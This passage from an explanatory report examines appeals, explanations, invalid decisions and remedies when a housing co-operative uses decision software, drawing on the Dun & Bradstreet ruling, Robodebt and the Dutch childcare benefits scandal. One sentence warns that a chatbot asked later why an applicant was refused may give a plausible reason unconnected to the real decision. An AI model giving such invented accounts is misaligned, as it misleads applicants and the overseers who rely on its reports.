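5. Once a year, members decide 20 applications without the system, working from exported files.

At half an hour per file, the reading takes 24 hours a year and the drill takes ten, plus time at one meeting. Three readers won't detect a subtle bias, but they should notice if nobody is giving reasons or if the same document keeps going missing. If the supplier rejects the third rule, the co-operative can still use the system to draft minutes and newsletters, but shouldn't use it on housing applications.

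## Appeals, invalid decisions and penalties

If the housing committee's members catch 40 per cent of the software's wrong refusals, 36 eligible households still get a refusal letter. Most will assume the refusal is correct. They can challenge it only if the committee tells them enough to spot the mistake.

### What a refused applicant needs to know

In *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, the AI Now Institute advises cities to avoid AI for critical decisions about people's lives. It says cities that use AI anyway should tell people beforehand and let them opt out. Afterwards, the city should explain what the AI decided or recommended, how it affected the result and which personal data the AI used. The city should also tell people how to correct that data and appeal to a human reviewer.

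This advice covers recommendations as well as decisions, so it would apply on the estate even though a member signs every refusal. If 100 applicants used the opt-out, members would have to read about 80 files that the software would otherwise have accepted, which is a modest 40 hours of work.

The leading European ruling on how much a company must explain about an automated decision began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned down a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The little information that company gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that it had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the dispute continued over what she should receive. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the EU court's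 adviser on the case, Richard de la Tour (2024) reports that a court-appointed expert wanted CK to have the formula, plus details of at least 25 comparable people so that she could check it.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be more useful. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case.

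Suppose the estate's income limit is £30,000 and an applicant earns £600 every two weeks, or £15,600 a year. The software treats her payslips as weekly and calculates her income as £31,200. If the committee writes only that her income is over the limit, she can't check the calculation. To find the mistake, she needs to be told that the committee counted £600 a week and that she would have qualified with an income under £30,000.

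The ruling concerns solely automated decisions under Article 22, so a committee whose members really make the decisions may have to explain less. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when people decide on the basis of a high-risk system's output, but it will have little effect until the delayed rules on those systems apply. The committee should explain its refusals anyway, because its members already have to record their reasons. It should copy the explanation from that record, because a chatbot asked a month later why the committee refused someone may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

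Even a good explanation takes the rules for granted. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that research on how people can reverse an automated decision usually starts after someone else has set the target. An applicant can learn how to get under the income limit, but she needs access to the members' meeting to argue that the limit is unfair.

### An appeal that can change the result

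The people who hear the appeal should not have worked on the first decision. Each refusal has two readers, which leaves five of the seven members available, and two of them could form a panel. The panel should start from the applicant's documents, accept new evidence and have the power to overturn the refusal. Supervising an automated answer would not be enough, although Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires only that of online platforms.

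The timing of appeals matters as much as their independence. The committee should hear appeals before it votes on offers of homes, and hold back a home if a late appeal might affect who gets it.

For mistakes discovered later, Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging the options a person lost and repairing that loss. On the estate, the committee could rerun the year's ranking with the correct data. About two of the 36 households would have got a home (36 × 60 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 2.1), and those households should get the next suitable homes. The rest should go back on the list with their original application dates.

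### Why appeals reveal so few errors

If one in ten of the 36 wrongly refused households appeals and every appeal succeeds, three or four errors are found, and more than 30 households never learn that they qualified.

The share of appeals that succeed is a better guide to the committee's error rate than the share of refusals that stand. If its members overturned 24 refusals and made no other changes, 216 refusal letters went out. With three or four successful appeals, the committee could truthfully report that more than 98 per cent of its refusals stood, although one in six was wrong. If one in ten of the 180 rightly refused households also appealed, there would be about 22 appeals in total and one in six would succeed, the same as the true error rate. But people who appeal aren't a random sample. Confident people and people who know the rules appeal more, so the committee still needs its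 blind checks.

If one in ten refused applicants appeals, each successful appeal represents about ten wrongful refusals. A successful appeal should therefore trigger a search for other affected cases whenever its cause could have affected someone else. Such causes include a misread payslip, a confusing question on the form, and a member's misunderstanding of a rule. If the applicant forgot to send a document, correcting that one file is enough, unless several people forgot the same document.

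In the case of the fortnightly payslips, a member would look for other refused applicants paid every two weeks. She would have to search the original documents, because the software recorded those payslips as weekly. If 30 of the 216 refused files contain fortnightly payslips, rereading those 30 would take 15 hours. The committee should then write to each household it wronged, without waiting for an appeal. It should also use the log to find out when the fault began, because last year's applicants may have had fortnightly payslips too.

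Some faults will never produce an appeal. If a fault affects five households and each has a one-in-ten chance of appealing, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them will (0.9⁵).

### When a refusal or an offer is invalid

Suppose a wrong setting causes the software to email all 240 refusals overnight, before any member has opened a file. Under the clause drafted for the committee, an application stays open until a member completes the record, so all 240 applications would still be open. The members could apologise, tell the applicants to ignore the email, and continue reading the files.

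Without such a clause, applicants may have to go to court. In England, a public body's unlawful decision usually stands in practice until a court sets it aside, and a challenger must normally act promptly and within three months. The court must refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake, unless there is an exceptional public interest. So although the software broke the limit 240 times, the 180 applicants who didn't qualify would probably get nothing. German law treats an administrative act as void from the start only if its error is serious and obvious. Other unlawful acts remain in force until somebody annuls or withdraws them.

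A private co-operative's rules bind the co-operative and its members, so a member can sue over a breach. An applicant for membership usually can't, and has to rely on other law, such as data protection or discrimination law.

The committee members should withdraw the letters for the 240 refusals, read the files and make new decisions, with a new period for appeals. The general law of agency does allow *ratification*, which means that someone can approve an act done in their name without authority, if they could have done it themselves. This works well when an employee orders roof tiles a week before the board approves the money, but it works badly for refusals that require judgment, because a single vote on the whole batch doesn't supply the missing judgment on each file. Revenue NSW had much the same problem when it added a sign-off to its daily batch of debt orders.

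In a UK residents' company, the members can also ratify a director's breach of duty, without counting that director's own vote. This settles the matter between the director and the company but does not help the applicant.

Invalid offers are harder to undo, because a family may have moved in. In *Birmingham City Council v Qasim* (2009), a council employee had arranged tenancies for people outside the council's allocation scheme. The Court of Appeal held that the tenancies were valid, so the breach of the scheme was no reason to evict the tenants. An estate could follow the same principle even where the law doesn't require it, by adding a fifth paragraph to the committee's clause:

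> 5. A refusal or offer that breaches this rule has no effect. But a household that has signed a tenancy in good faith keeps its home, and the committee must pay the reasonable costs of anyone who relied in good faith on an offer before signing.

This makes the committee answer for the mistake. The family that moved in stays, and the family that should have had the home gets the next suitable one. It also stops the committee from disowning an automated letter without consequence, as the Australian tax office did when it told Mr Pintarich that nobody had decided to waive his interest.

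### Robodebt

Two national scandals show how slow and expensive it is to remedy a fault once it has spread. Both were far larger than anything a housing committee could cause, and neither involved a language model.

The software behind Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare payments between 2015 and 2019, took people's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $13,000 in 13 fortnights of work and then spent 13 fortnights on benefits. The software assigned her $500 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing, which produced a debt she didn't owe. Automation directly caused harm by calculating false debts in huge numbers. But officials chose the method, and a clerk using it with a calculator would have reached the same false figures more slowly.

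In November 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million plus $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A royal commission later called the Robodebt scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to Women's Agenda's *Government reaches $475 million settlement with Robodebt victims*. The commission also revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations. The victims' lawyers used such evidence to appeal against the first settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million.

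SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that Robodebt harmed about 450,000 people but only about 125,000 registered for the new settlement. That is 28 per cent, though some of the others may not have been eligible. The average payment is $3,800. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

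RNZ (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion. SBS gives the value of the unlawful debts as $1.76 billion, so most of the total was money the government was never entitled to. That leaves roughly a quarter for interest, compensation, and legal and administrative costs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefit and accused many of them of fraud. It used a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Amnesty's researchers found that this gave people of other nationalities higher risk scores (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

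Automation played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt. People were involved in much of the process, and they made the harm worse. The model helped to choose whom to examine, but officials then demanded back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts accepted until 2019. Fraud teams also pursued all the parents at particular childcare agencies without relying on the model's risk scores.

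By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. These figures come from Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report to parliament. The award includes 25 per cent of the amount a parent lost and €500 for every half-year of trouble, and totals at least €30,000. The average award is about €40,400.

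Each applicant gets a quick first check and then a full review, without having to appeal. The full review recognised 14,805 parents whom the first check had missed, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to members of parliament. Formal objections to the full review added only 92. This comparison slightly understates the value of objections, because the full review had already corrected most of the mistakes and 8,703 objections of various kinds were still open at the end of 2025. If the full review had been available only on appeal, thousands of those 14,805 parents might have accepted the first answer. 5,286 people did give up after a negative first check, and some of them probably qualified.

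The scheme's appeals have been slow. The committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks in late 2025, although the legal limit for the whole decision is 12 weeks plus one six-week extension. The agency does not have to follow the committee's advice. Between September 2025 and March 2026 it departed from that advice in 24 cases to the applicant's disadvantage, and nobody counts the departures in applicants' favour.

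The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including debt relief and other support. Parents can also claim for further damage, such as illness. The foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675 a month to meet the end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)). By October the government was expected to miss that target, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

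| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What automation did | Calculated false debts | Helped choose whom to investigate |
| People | About 450,000 affected | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025 |
| Average compensation | A$3,800 from the second settlement, besides refunds | About €40,400 |
| What victims had to do | Register for the second settlement | Apply for recognition |
| Expected wait | Some payments start in mid-2028 | Some claims will probably run past 2027 |

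It was easier to undo the debts in Australia, because records showed how much each person had paid. Valuing the rest of the damage took years in both countries. A housing committee that keeps the original documents, the recommendations and the members' reasons can at least find the people it wronged and see what they should have received.

### Who can enforce the limits

| Who | What they can do | Main weakness |
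|---|---|---|
| Courts | Set a decision aside, order a new one, award damages | Somebody has to sue, usually within a short time |
| Ombudsmen | Investigate conduct and recommend a remedy | Many can't force a body to comply |
| Data protection regulators | Order changes, stop the processing, impose fines | They can't allocate a home |
| Auditors | Examine the whole system without a complaint | They rarely settle individual cases |
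| Members | Suspend the system, change the rules, remove the committee | Refused applicants often have no vote |

Fines under the GDPR for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries may exempt public bodies. A regulator is much more likely to reprimand a volunteer committee or order it to change its process than to fine it. People can also claim compensation for damage a breach caused them.

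Financial penalties don't always change behaviour, especially if the people responsible don't pay them. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date. It missed the date in 14,083 cases (79 per cent), even though late decisions can cost it penalty payments. The agency lacked the capacity to decide faster, and taxpayers covered the penalties. A fine on the estate's co-operative would likewise come out of the residents' rent.

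A small body should favor penalties that stop the harm. If the software sends a refusal by itself, its access should end that day, and only a members' meeting should be able to restore it. The committee should publish each breach and its response. Removal from office is appropriate for a member who deliberately evades a limit, for example by collecting four colleagues' signing keys. Standard contracts often limit what a customer can recover, so the supplier's contract should require it to pay for rechecking the files if its software caused the fault.

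### Blaming the person nearest the mistake

The easiest person to punish is usually the one whose name is on the decision letter. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened.

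An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The employee in the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people are bad at, watching a car drive itself for hours.

On the estate, the test with planted errors gives the committee a fairer standard for judging a member's mistake. If members typically miss 60 per cent of wrong refusals, a member who misses a misread payslip has done no worse than the others, and the fault lies with the software, the screen or the workload. If the log shows that she signed 34 refusals in ten minutes without opening a document, much of the blame is hers, though the committee should still ask why the system allowed it. Members who kept the software running after it failed a test carry more responsibility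 than the reviewing member in either case.

Blaming the design can also excuse everyone. The judge who approved the second Robodebt settlement criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions, and nearly all the settlement money came from the public. The person named in the members' brief should therefore answer for keeping the system switched on. That person needs to see every test result and upheld appeal, and must be authorised to switch the system off without asking the supplier or the chair.
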